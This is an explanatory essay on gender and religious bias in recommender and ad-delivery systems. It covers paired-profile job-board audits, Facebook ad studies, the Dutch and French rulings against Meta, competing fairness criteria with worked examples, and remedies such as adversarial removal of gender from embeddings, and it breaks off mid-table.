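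Stereotypically female wording best predicted which profile had seen a job. It alone explained about 9% of the variation in whether a unique job went to the man or the woman, while pay, education, experience and firm size together explained 1.4%. An audit that compared only salaries would have missed most of the differences in what the boards showed the two profiles.

The 12.4% figure is harder to interpret. The researchers point out that job boards may spread vacancies among applicants to avoid overcrowding, and recommendations can vary by chance. The experiment had no twin profiles of the same gender, so nobody can tell how much of the 12.4% comes from gender. The systematic differences in wording are better evidence, because random variation would send as many "patient" jobs to men as to women.

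### Which part of the system caused the gaps

Job boards can base recommendations on a profile's contents, recruiters' reactions to it, and the applicant's behaviour. Zhang and Kuhn separated these sources by timing, because a job board has only the contents of a new profile to use.

At the first login, the gaps in experience, firm size and both kinds of wording were 88% to 118% of their size in the whole experiment. The pay gap was 77% of its full size but was not statistically significant in this smaller sample. The profiles had not yet applied for any jobs and recruiters had not had time to look at them, so neither applications nor recruiters' actions can explain these early gaps.

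Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the job boards must use the declared gender as an input, which Chinese law does not explicitly prohibit. But they changed the name and the gender field together, so the experiment shows only that the boards used at least one of them. They think the boards are unlikely to infer gender from names when users already declare it. Adding profiles with unisex names could confirm this.

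Their method cannot show how the boards used gender. A board might match a profile directly to the text of vacancies, or it might find similar job seekers and recommend jobs they applied for or jobs posted by recruiters who liked them. If women on a board had often applied for jobs with flexible hours, a model trained on those applications could recommend such jobs to a new female profile, even if its user had never expressed an interest in them.

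The evidence about recruiters is weaker. In the two weeks between the first and second logins, the profiles weren't used, but recruiters could find and open them. The share of unique jobs in the top ten rose from 9.7% to 12.2% over that period. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often also had less overlap in their recommendations. Both results suggest that the boards respond to recruiters' interest. However, an occupation with many vacancies may attract more views and also give the board more jobs to choose from, which would reduce the overlap without any influence from recruiters. Zhang and Kuhn tested this explanation and found that it probably doesn't explain the whole relationship.

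Recruiters' reactions may also have widened the gap in stereotypically female wording, which was larger for pairs that recruiters had viewed more often. The increase in this gap between the first two logins was not quite significant even at the 10% level (p = 0.105). The gaps in pay, experience, education, firm size and male wording did not grow.

The profiles' own applications might also have added to the difference. By the last login, the share of unique jobs had reached 17.6%, and the gap in female wording had grown from about 0.07 to over 0.10 standard deviations since the second login (p = 0.009). This would happen if the boards learned from applications, because each profile kept applying for the slightly stereotyped jobs at the top of its list. But recruiters were still reacting during the same weeks, which could also explain the growth. In a cleaner test, the researchers compared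 lists taken seconds apart, just before and just after each set of applications. The lists overlapped less after the applications, but none of the gaps in job characteristics grew significantly. The test had little statistical power, so it does not settle whether the applications contributed.

The lower overlap doesn't by itself show an effect of gender. The lists for two identical profiles could also diverge, because small differences between lists lead to different job applications, which can then change later recommendations.

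### How far the small gap extends

The woman and man in each pair held the same kind of job and asked for the same kind, and the boards mostly recommended what they asked for. The experiment therefore measures steering within a narrow occupation. It cannot show whether a board would recommend different occupations to a woman and a man with less definite plans.

Comparing paired profiles also leaves out most of the overall difference between the recommendations real women and men receive. If more women ask for administrative jobs and more men ask for engineering jobs, their recommendations will differ much more than those of the paired profiles. Gender may have influenced these choices long before the job search began.

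Real applicants could also widen or narrow the gaps. A board might stop recommending stereotyped jobs to a woman who ignores them and recommend more to one who accepts them. The boards also suggest seven to fifteen similar jobs right after each application, and three of the four have a button to apply to all of them at once. The experiment did not test these suggestions.

The gaps varied somewhat between occupations. The pay gap was larger in male-dominated jobs, and the gap in stereotypically female wording was largest for profiles seeking female-dominated or entry-level jobs. A woman looking for a first job as an administrative assistant may therefore encounter more stereotyping than average.

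### When women cost more to reach

A job board recommends vacancies partly because they suit an applicant. Job ads on a social network must also compete with all other advertisers' ads for the same person's attention, and this competition alone can create a gender gap in who sees the job ads.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries with the text "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women.

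Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest could not explain the gap. A shortage of women on Facebook could not explain it either. The gap was also unrelated to women's education, their participation in the workforce or general gender inequality in each country.

Differences in advertising prices fitted the evidence better. Advertisers pay more on average to reach women than men, and the price difference was especially large in the age group where the careers advertisement reached the fewest women relative to men. A possible reason is that women are more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an advertisement, as they were at one online retailer.

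Facebook chooses each advertisement through an auction that considers both the bid and the likelihood of a click. In an invented example, a careers site will pay 20 cents per click and 1% of people click, so each view is worth 0.2 cents to the site. If a shop bids 0.3 cents to reach a woman and 0.1 cents to reach a man, the careers site wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, although nobody intends to keep women from seeing its advertisement. Even if 1.4% of women clicked, a view by a woman would be worth only 0.28 cents to the careers site, and the shop would still win.

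The evidence for this explanation is indirect because Lambrecht and Tucker did not randomise the prices and took them from a separate dataset. They did find that a similar advertisement got more views from men than from women on three other platforms. When they tried to correct the imbalance with separate campaigns for women and men, the original platform rejected the attempt because US law prohibits aiming a job advertisement at only one gender.

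### Pairing jobs with equal qualifications

An advertisement for engineers might reach more men because more men are qualified engineers. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for this by comparing advertisements for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of women and men. One pair was a job selling cars and a job selling jewellery.

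The comparison can be written as

skew = women's share of the jewellery audience − women's share of the car audience

If women made up 55% of the people who saw the jewellery advertisement and 40% of those who saw the car advertisement, the skew would be 15 percentage points. A difference in sales skills between women and men would not explain this skew, because it would affect both audiences. Prices are also an unlikely cause, because the two advertisements run at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so both advertisers face the same competition for women's attention.

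Imana and colleagues found a skew of this kind in the delivery of job advertisements on Facebook, but not in the delivery of comparable advertisements on LinkedIn. A gender gap on one platform therefore does not prove that there is a gap on another.

People with similar qualifications may have different interests. If women click on jewellery vacancies more often than on car vacancies, a system that maximises clicks could produce the skew, whether or not that excuses the platform. Zhang and Kuhn also note that researchers who buy advertisements have limited control over the viewers' qualifications. Paired job profiles give researchers more control, but advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn can reach real people whose histories no test account could reproduce.

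### The Dutch and French decisions on Meta

The campaign group Global Witness placed paid Facebook advertisements for real vacancies in six countries, including the Netherlands and France, using neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that in these tests men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

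Higher prices for advertising to women cannot by themselves explain this pattern, because they would shift advertisements for both kinds of job towards men. But mechanics and preschool teachers need different training, so this test, unlike the car and jewellery pair, does not separate gender from qualifications or interests. It measures who saw the advertisements, not what would happen if a user changed the gender on their account.

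On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta Ireland, which manages Facebook advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the case.

Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, sets out the Institute's reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in...*. Showing people job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. The Global Witness research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut but did not. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it.

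This reasoning puts much of the burden of explanation on Meta, which can examine its algorithm while outsiders cannot. Outsiders had to show a convincing pattern, but they did not have to find the part of the algorithm that caused it.

Meta did provide one piece of evidence about the cause. It "acknowledged that the gender data point can be part of the algorithm", according to the decision quoted in Dotto's CNN article, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta also named age, interests and location at the hearing. The Institute found no age discrimination, although the complainants had argued that some age groups saw certain advertisements more often than others. Bannor suspects that religion and ethnicity could also affect delivery, but said that Meta had not commented on them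 and that the research could detect only gender and age.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, similarly decided on 10 October 2025 that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and so discriminates indirectly (quoted in HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job ad delivery non-discriminatory, and gave Meta three months to report on its measures.

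A Meta spokesperson said of the French ruling, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. In the Dutch case, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it and declined to comment to CNN on the outcome.

In 2023, Meta told CNN that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. The restriction covers the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, including the Netherlands and France. It applies to the audience an advertiser requests, while both decisions concern how Facebook's algorithm then delivers the advertisement, so an employer who asks to reach everyone can still get an audience made up mostly of men.

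The Dutch decision is not legally binding, but experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. One Dutch lawyer said the decision could also lead to fines or orders from the data protection regulator. Anadolu Ajansı interviewed Bannor in October 2026 and reported on both decisions, but mentioned no fine, court judgment or change to the algorithm in response.

Dotto reports that Meta had already modified its algorithm for delivering housing, employment and credit advertisements in the United States after lawsuits over them. A settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements required a new delivery system. Global Witness has criticised Meta for not making the same changes worldwide.

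### Applying these methods to video and news feeds

An auditor can use the first-login test on any platform that has a gender field, but the result may be less realistic on a video platform. A new job profile already contains an occupation, a degree, several years of experience and a salary, whereas a new video account is almost empty. The closest equivalent to Zhang and Kuhn's profiles would be two video accounts with the same substantial watch history, which an auditor could create using the method for copying TikTok accounts.

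Their analysis of wording is easier to reuse. An auditor could save the titles recommended to paired accounts, remove those that both accounts received, and test which words are more common on each side. As on the job boards, the auditor should use outside sources to decide which words count as stereotypes. A difference in the number of unique videos would not be enough, because the TikTok feeds of identical accounts can differ far more than the job lists did.

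A job ad states the skills it requires, which gives auditors a reason to expect ads for two sales jobs to reach similar people. Entertainment and news are harder to pair because viewers don't need qualifications. If the platform reports viewers' gender, an auditor could publish two news videos that differ only in presenter or topic and compare their audiences, but would need another reason why the audiences should match.

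Some of the causes are specific to jobs and advertising. Recruiters care whom they hire, and a job board can use their reactions to applicants to decide which vacancies an applicant sees. Zhang and Kuhn contrast this with shopping and entertainment, where sellers rarely mind who their customers are. Advertising prices affect which advertisements appear in a feed but do not directly determine which ordinary posts or videos appear. An audit of a feed should therefore count advertisements separately, or a difference in the price of advertising to women and men could be mistaken for a difference in what the recommender selects for them.

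The Dutch decision depends on equal treatment law and on treating job advertisements as a service, so it does not establish that showing women more political videos, or men more videos about cars, would also be unlawful. Differences in pay also make it obvious which group is harmed in a job audit, which is not the case for most differences in entertainment.

The small gaps on the Chinese job boards are not a reason to expect small gaps in video feeds. The job boards used each person's stated occupation, which kept the recommendations for women and men similar. Video platforms usually have to infer what a viewer wants, which leaves more room for gender, or anything correlated with it, to affect the recommendations.

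## Judging whether a difference is unfair

Recommenders are supposed to show different people different things, so anyone who calls a difference between women's and men's feeds unfair has to say what the feeds should have had in common. A group that is shown lower-paid vacancies is being shown something worse, which is not true of a group that is shown baking videos instead of football videos.

Whether a difference is unfair also depends on which groups it affects. According to the entry on discrimination in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts apply only to groups that shape how people deal with one another in important parts of life. Gender and religion qualify, but the length of people's toenails does not. On these accounts, a difference in how a recommender treats football fans and baking fans is therefore not discrimination unless it also divides people by something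 like gender.

### Four criteria

Equal exposure requires each group to receive the same content on average. For sport, the condition is

E[share of sport in the feed | woman] = E[share of sport in the feed | man]

In the ideal case of what researchers often call demographic parity, each item is equally likely to reach each demographic group (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026, *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*). An auditor can also weight videos by their position in the list. A common weight for position j is 1/log₂(1 + j), which counts the top video about 3.5 times as much as the tenth.

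*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) gives two criticisms of the criterion: enforcing it often makes recommendations much less accurate, and groups rarely have equal claims to what the system distributes. For example, people who dislike football have no claim to football videos, although people of every ethnicity may have an equal claim to attention on a dating app.

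Equal usefulness requires the recommender to serve each group equally well. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, define the usefulness of a list to one user as

U = exposure given to items the user wants / the most exposure those items could get

The criterion is then E[U | woman] = E[U | man]. Lists that are equally bad for women and men would meet it, so the researchers also set a target for how useful the lists must be. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) raises the separate concern that equally effective recommendations can still give each group different items and so perpetuate stereotypes.

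Counterfactual fairness requires the same result when only the attribute changes. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) explains it as the condition that a sensitive attribute should not be a cause of the recommendations. In symbols,

P(L_z | X = x, Z = z) = P(L_z′ | X = x, Z = z)

Z is the user's gender, and z is its actual value. L_z is the list the user gets, and L_z′ is the list the same user would get with gender z′. X is the set of the user's features that do not causally depend on gender.

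The right test depends on whether watch history belongs in X. If it does, the test changes the gender field and keeps the history, which measures the effect of the stated attribute. But if being a woman influenced what someone watched, the strict definition requires knowing what she would have watched as a man. No outsider can observe that, so the example below uses the narrower test.

Calibration compares a list with the individual's own past interests. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Steck. In Steck's example, someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get about 70% romance and 30% action. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

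KL = Σ p(c) × ln[p(c) / q(c)]

Here p(c) is the share of category c in the user's history and q(c) is its share in the list. The result is 0 when the two match. (In work on risk scores, "calibration" means something else, that people with a score of 0.8 turn out to succeed 80% of the time, as *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) explains.)

### Four users and three recommenders

On a hypothetical platform, men generally watch more sport and women more baking. Anna and Ben have identical viewing histories, half sport and half baking, but Anna's account is listed as female and Ben's as male. Carla, a woman, has a history that is 90% sport, and David, a man, has one that is 90% baking.

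Each of them would enjoy ten of the videos now on the platform, split in the same proportions as their history. A feed has ten equally prominent places, and the platform fills each subject's places with videos the person would enjoy before it adds any others. It could use one of three recommenders:

- "Own history" copies the proportions in each user's history.
- "Same mix" gives everyone seven sport videos and three baking videos.
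- "Gender adjustment" starts from the history, then swaps two sport videos for baking if the user is a woman and two baking videos for sport if the user is a man.

| Recommender | Anna | Ben | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | 5 sport, enjoys 10 | 5 sport, enjoys 10 | 9 sport, enjoys 10 | 1 sport, enjoys 10 |
| Same mix | 7 sport, enjoys 8 | 7 sport, enjoys 8 | 7 sport, enjoys 8 | 7 sport, enjoys 4 |
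| Gender adjustment | 3 sport, enjoys 8 | 7 sport, enjoys 8 | 7 sport, enjoys 8 | 3 sport, enjoys 8 |

David enjoys only four videos in the same mix because it has one sport video he likes, six he doesn't, and three baking videos. The four criteria give these verdicts:

| Criterion | Own history | Same mix | Gender adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure (sport, women and men) | Fails: 70% and 30% | Passes: 70% and 70% | Passes: 50% and 50% |
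| Equal usefulness (women and men) | Passes: 100% and 100% | Fails: 80% and 60% | Passes: 80% and 80% |
| Same result when gender changes (sport, Anna and Ben) | Passes: 5 and 5 | Passes: 7 and 7 | Fails: 3 and 7 |
| Calibration (average KL) | Passes: 0 | Fails: 0.27 | Fails: 0.10 |

No recommender passes all four tests, and a better algorithm would not change that. A perfectly calibrated recommender shows each user content in the same proportions as their own history, so each group's average feed matches its average history. If those averages differ between groups, exposure must differ too, and no recommender could meet a regulator's demand for both equal exposure and exact calibration.

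The gender adjustment passes both group tests, even though it pushes every user towards a stereotype, because the four users are unusual. The women's histories average 70% sport and the men's 30%, so lowering the women's share by 20 points and raising the men's by 20 brings both to 50%. Among typical users, with women at 30% and men at 70%, the same adjustment would produce 10% for women and 90% for men.

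Taturyan and colleagues warn that equal totals can hide gaps in individual categories. Under the gender adjustment, Anna gets three of the five sport videos she would enjoy and Carla gets seven of nine, an average of 69%, while Ben and David get all of theirs. For baking, the figures are reversed. It matters that these percentages are shares of what each user would enjoy in the category. The main version of their category test divides by the user's whole ideal list instead, so it would show a 40-point gap in sport even under "own history", where everyone gets everything they want. They acknowledge that such a gap may partly reflect how often each group is interested in the category.

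*The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (2020) suggests that a recommender may be unfair if it is less well calibrated for one group than another, meaning that it matches that group's tastes less well. The same mix fails this test, with an average KL of 0.10 for the women and 0.44 for the men. The gender adjustment passes because it distorts both groups' feeds by the same amount.

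Vassøy and colleagues argue that the choice of fairness criterion can depend on whether one thinks the data are accurate or biased. Someone who believes that women's and men's career preferences are closer than old records suggest has a reason to want more similar recommendations for the two groups, while someone who trusts the records has a reason to want recommendations that work equally well for both.

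### Whether a history shows what people want

The simplest defence of a gendered feed is that it follows its users' tastes. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) reports the view that sensitive attributes can fairly influence interests, as when ethnic background affects cultural preferences, so removing their influence makes recommendations worse. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) similarly argues that groups may legitimately differ in how much they want flexible hours or remote work, and that forcing their job recommendations to be identical could make the recommendations less useful to everyone.

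Preference can justify a difference in feeds only as far as tastes differ. If sport makes up 30% of women's viewing but only 10% of their feeds, preference does not explain the 20-point gap. It also cannot justify the difference between Anna's feed and Ben's.

A deeper objection is that clicks may not show what people would choose on reflection. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about tweets from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The engagement-based algorithm chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Yet users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models how this could happen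 when people act on impulses they don't endorse. In the model, some changes in content that raise engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, so a platform that measures only engagement cannot tell whether users are better off.

Asking people what they want also has limits. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of news reading, the category that a user clicked most was among their stated interests for 77% of 698 users. The paper does not treat the other 23% as a failure of the profiles, because what people read also varies with the situation. Switching a platform from clicks to surveys might also reduce one problem but worsen another. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by users' stated preferences, it contained less anger and hostility but possibly more tweets that matched the reader's views.

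Even a considered preference may result from what someone has been able to see. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to limited options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives Jon Elster's example of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. It also describes a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards. A girl whose feed has been full of beauty advice for years might sincerely want more of it, and her clicks would then count as evidence that the feed matched her preferences.

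The best reply is that parents, schools and friends shape everyone's tastes too, and nobody concludes from this that adults have no preferences of their own. According to the encyclopedia, Marilyn Friedman argues that even a preference formed under oppression can be autonomous if the person has reflected on it and endorsed it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that users often consent to having their tastes changed. For example, someone may use a music service to learn to like jazz. The paper therefore recommends that systems learn people's meta-preferences, or how people want their preferences to change.

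In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommenders can influence who people are as well as what they do. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) dispute the standard justification for recommenders, which is that they benefit people by estimating and satisfying their preferences.

An audit can test whether a user is free to develop a new preference, though it cannot determine whether an existing one is authentic. For example, an auditor could give accounts set to female and male the same history of baking videos, then have all of them start watching football. If football takes twice as long to reach a third of the feed on the female accounts as on the male ones, the platform is making it harder for women to leave a typical pattern, and "she only watches baking" is a poor defence. If it takes equally long on both, the defence is stronger, particularly for adults.

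### Group averages for new users

A recommender has almost no information about someone who has just signed up, so a guess based on gender may be better than no guess. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) describes an early recommender called Grundy that started from gender stereotypes, which users could then correct in conversation. It also describes a more recent system in 300 Beijing restaurants, where KFC and the technology company Baidu suggested meals after guessing customers' age and gender from their faces. Baidu's press release gave as examples a chicken burger meal for a man in his early twenties and porridge with soybean milk for a woman in her fifties.

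Such guesses have both benefits and drawbacks. Suppose that 70% of new female users enjoy only baking videos and 30% enjoy only sport. The table shows how many of the ten videos in a first feed each group would enjoy.

| First feed for women | Baking fans | Sport fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 baking, 5 sport | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 baking, 3 sport | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 10 baking | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The all-baking feed is best on average but useless to almost a third of the women. It also gives a sport fan no sport video to click, so her clicks can't correct the system's guess. The 7–3 feed lets her correct it, but compared with an even split, it shows women an average of less than one extra video they like and shows her two fewer.

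Untypical users may pay a similar price even when nobody enters their gender. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, ran five common algorithms on film ratings from 5,180 people. They measured stereotyping for each user as

ST = distance of the user's tastes from the average taste − distance of the user's list from the average list

A positive score means that the list is more ordinary than the user's tastes. Users with unusual tastes tended to have higher scores. Women are a minority in this dataset, and the lists matched their tastes less well than men's, averaged over the five algorithms. But which gender was stereotyped more depended on the algorithm.

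Ahn and Lin's formula compares everyone with the average of all users, so it can miss stereotyping by gender. Under the gender adjustment in the four-user example, Carla scores 0.35 and Anna scores −0.08. Anna's list has moved towards typical female viewing, but her negative score wrongly indicates that it has become more individual. An auditor interested in gender should instead measure the distance to the average for the user's own gender.

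It is reasonable to object when a platform lets a weaker group average override good evidence about a particular person. Using gender to choose a new user's first ten videos is much easier to justify than using it to recommend different videos to Anna and Ben, who both have a full history. People sometimes object more broadly that a recommender should treat them as individuals and not as members of a group. This is less convincing because, taken literally, it would rule out collaborative filtering, which always generalises from other people.

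### Separate political information

A difference can matter to a society even if every user is satisfied. Tan and colleagues argue that groups who live in different information environments may, over time, come to differ in their understanding of politics and in their political opportunities. In their YouTube experiment, law and crime made up almost twice as large a share of political recommendations for accounts with typically male viewing habits as for the other accounts. If recommendations to real women and men differed like this, the two groups might go into an election with different ideas of the country's main problems.

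People may also be unable to notice the difference. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025) argues that profiling can deprive people of what they need to interpret their own experiences, partly by fragmenting what they know. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing earlier work by Milano and colleagues, says that people cannot judge the quality of content that others see. Anna doesn't know that Ben gets four more sport videos. If the videos were job advertisements, she would not know what she had missed, so she would not know to complain.

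Defenders of personalised news can reply that people have always read different newspapers, and that someone who follows environmental policy closely may contribute more than someone who skims everything. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) shows that the answer depends on what one thinks democracy requires. Under its liberal and participatory models, news recommendations should match the reader's interests closely. Under other models, it expects recommendations to diverge more from those interests. The evidence of harm is also thin, since Tan and colleagues say they do not infer political consequences from their results, and feeds are rarely anyone's only source of news.

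The civic argument supports a shared minimum, in which everyone should see certain content, such as the main news about an election, but feeds can differ beyond that. An auditor could choose 20 major stories in advance and count how many reached each group. If one group received 18 and the other received 9, that would be a civic problem even if both groups' feeds were equally political. If both received 18, a difference in the remaining political videos would matter much less.

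### Hatred and misogyny

Equal exposure across groups can be the wrong goal when the content is harmful. In the Arabic audit, the male Sunni accounts received 46 more hateful recommendations per 1,000 than the female ones. YouTube could equalize exposure by adding the same number to the women's feeds, but this would make nobody better off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two wrongs involved in an example about schools. A state that educates white children but not black children discriminates, which is a wrong that depends on the comparison. It also denies black children an education, which would be wrong however it treated anyone else. Exposure to hatred resembles the second wrong. The appropriate standard is a limit that applies to every group:

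E[share of hateful content | group g] ≤ limit, for every group g

Under this standard, a platform with a rate of 30% for everyone fails, while a platform with rates of 0.1% for women and 0.2% for men may be doing reasonably well, even though the relative risk is 2.

There are two good replies. First, comparing groups is still useful, because a gap may show where the fault lies, and a platform that cannot fix everything at once should know which group receives the most hateful content. Second, nobody can apply an absolute limit without deciding what counts as hateful. The Arabic audit's definition covered the belief that disbelievers will burn in hell, which some believers regard as ordinary doctrine. A platform that aimed for zero under that definition would have to remove many sermons, and its mistakes might affect one faith more than another.

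Two groups can also be shown the same amount of harmful content and be harmed differently. A misogynistic video may insult a young woman, while it may draw a young man into misogyny. Counting the video once for each viewer treats these harms as the same, so an audit should record whom a video attacks as well as who is shown it. The auditor can then report attacks on the viewer's own group separately from attacks on other groups.

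### Religious content and religious privacy

A believer may want many sermons and no attacks on other faiths. Suppose that 40% of a woman's history consists of sermons, none of them hostile to anyone. A feed that is also 40% religious can be perfectly calibrated by subject, with a KL divergence of 0, even if half of its religious videos attack another denomination. The measure would detect the attacks only if the auditor put them in a separate category from sermons.

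Recommendations matched to past interests can also keep reflecting beliefs a person no longer holds. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that old preferences may no longer be relevant, and that calibration can reduce variety for someone with a narrow history. For a person who has left a religion, the sermons in their history are a poor guide to what they want now, and seeing more of them may be distressing.

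The counterfactual test is harder to define for religion than for gender, because watching sermons may be part of practising a religion. If a Muslim user and a Christian user had exactly the same devotional viewing, at least one of them would be very unusual. The test makes more sense when applied to other signs of a user's religion, such as a name or a remark to a chatbot, than to the viewing itself.

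A different drawback of equal usefulness is that a platform would need to know its users' religions to check that it serves every religious group equally well. Many people keep their religion private, and disclosure can be dangerous for a convert in a hostile family or a member of a persecuted minority. A record made for a fairness check could leak, or a government could demand it, so a platform might do better to study volunteers than to label all its users by religion. The feed can also reveal a user's religion, since anyone who sees a shared screen may notice which preachers it recommends. Some users may reasonably prefer a less accurate feed that reveals less about them.

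Auditors should also be careful about treating religious preferences as harm that needs correcting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women recognise that this limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and standing it gives them. Narayan warns against seeing such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". If a woman like this watches videos about modest dress, recommending more of them is not by itself evidence of bias, although recommending them to every woman with a Muslim name would be.

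### Beyond two groups

The four-user example divides people into women and men, and most research does the same. Pinney and colleagues reviewed 598 papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021. Of the 73 that included gender as a variable of interest, most used two categories, sometimes after acknowledging that gender has more than two.

The criteria can accommodate more categories. For equal exposure or usefulness, an auditor can report the largest gap between any two groups. For the counterfactual test, the auditor should try every value the platform offers, including a blank field, because "non-binary" has no single opposite. Calibration needs no categories because it compares a person only with their own history, which is a considerable advantage for people who fit no category.

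Small groups are hard to measure. Suppose the share of political content in users' feeds has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error is then 0.3 points for an average over 1,000 women but 2.2 points for an average over 20 non-binary users, so a 3-point gap between the two groups could easily go unnoticed.

Combinations of attributes can hide a difference completely. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size, and the figures are the share of hateful videos in their feeds:

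| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Hindu | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Average | 6% | 6% | |

If Muslim women and Hindu men were shown twice as much hateful content as Muslim men and Hindu women, an audit of gender alone would find no gap, and neither would an audit of religion alone. The Arabic audit reported a significant gender gap only among its Sunni accounts, so the effect of gender may depend on religious identity, but that result is too uncertain to establish that it does.

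Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three genders, five religions and four age groups make 60 groups, so an audit with 2,000 participants would average about 33 people per group. An auditor can instead choose in advance a few combinations where there is a specific reason to expect harm, such as abuse aimed at Muslim women who veil, and recruit enough people from those groups to measure it.

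## Reducing unwanted differences

A gap between what women and men see can have several causes, and most remedies address only one of them. In the earlier example, where women saw 4 points more political content than men, deleting the gender field would have narrowed the gap by only 1 point. The choice of remedy therefore depends on how the attribute affects the recommendations. A new audit is then needed to check whether the gap shrank.

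### Deleting the stated field

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds similar users to show an advertisement to. Fair housing groups sued Facebook in March 2018, and in a 2019 settlement it agreed that the tool would ignore age, gender, religious views, zip code and several other profile fields for housing, credit and job advertisements. Facebook named the new version Special Ad Audiences.

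Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made audiences less skewed. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with known proportions of women and men. From each list, they built one audience with the old tool and one with the new tool, which ignored gender, and showed both the same advertisement for Google Search. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people reached through the old tool and 91.2% of those reached through the new one.

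Through the old tool, a list with equal numbers of women and men reached an audience that was only about 30% women, perhaps because of advertising prices. From that baseline, the all-women list raised women's share by about 66 points with the gender field and 61 points without it, so deleting the field removed only about 7% of the effect. The tool still used people's online behaviour, which evidently indicated gender well enough to replace the missing field. The researchers did not test religion, although religious views were among the deleted fields.

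Deleting gender from a model's inputs does little harm to recommendations for users with a long history, though new users may get worse recommendations at first. A platform that also deletes gender from all its records loses an easy way to check for gaps between women and men.

To test the remedy, an auditor can change only the gender field and check that the resulting feeds differ no more than those of two identical accounts. The auditor should also compare accounts with typically female and typically male histories, because data that correlates with gender may still make their feeds differ.

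### Removing gender from the embedding

Proxies affect recommendations through the user's embedding. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang et al., 2025) points out that an embedding can encode gender even when the training data does not mention it, so retraining without a gender column cannot solve the problem. Engineers can instead train the recommender to produce embeddings that a second model cannot use to infer gender.

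Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, did this with a recommender made of two networks. An encoder, f, compresses a user's history x into an embedding z, and a decoder, g, uses z to predict what the user likes. The researchers added an adversary, h, which guesses the user's gender y from z. They trained all three networks on one objective:

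min over f and g, max over h: L_rec(x) − L_adv(x, y)

L_rec is the recommender's error. L_adv is the error of the adversary, h, and equals −ln(the probability that h assigns to the user's actual gender). It is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%. Training adjusts h to make L_adv small and the encoder, f, to make it large, while also adjusting f and g to keep L_rec low. To train f against the adversary, the software calculates the change to the embedding that would reduce L_adv, reverses its sign, multiplies it by a constant λ and uses the result to update f. A larger λ gives more weight to hiding gender.

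After training, the researchers froze the recommender and trained a new probe to recover gender. The table gives the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy for women and for men, so guessing scores 50%. NDCG measures recommendation quality, with more credit for good items near the top.

| Data | Training | Gender recovery | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
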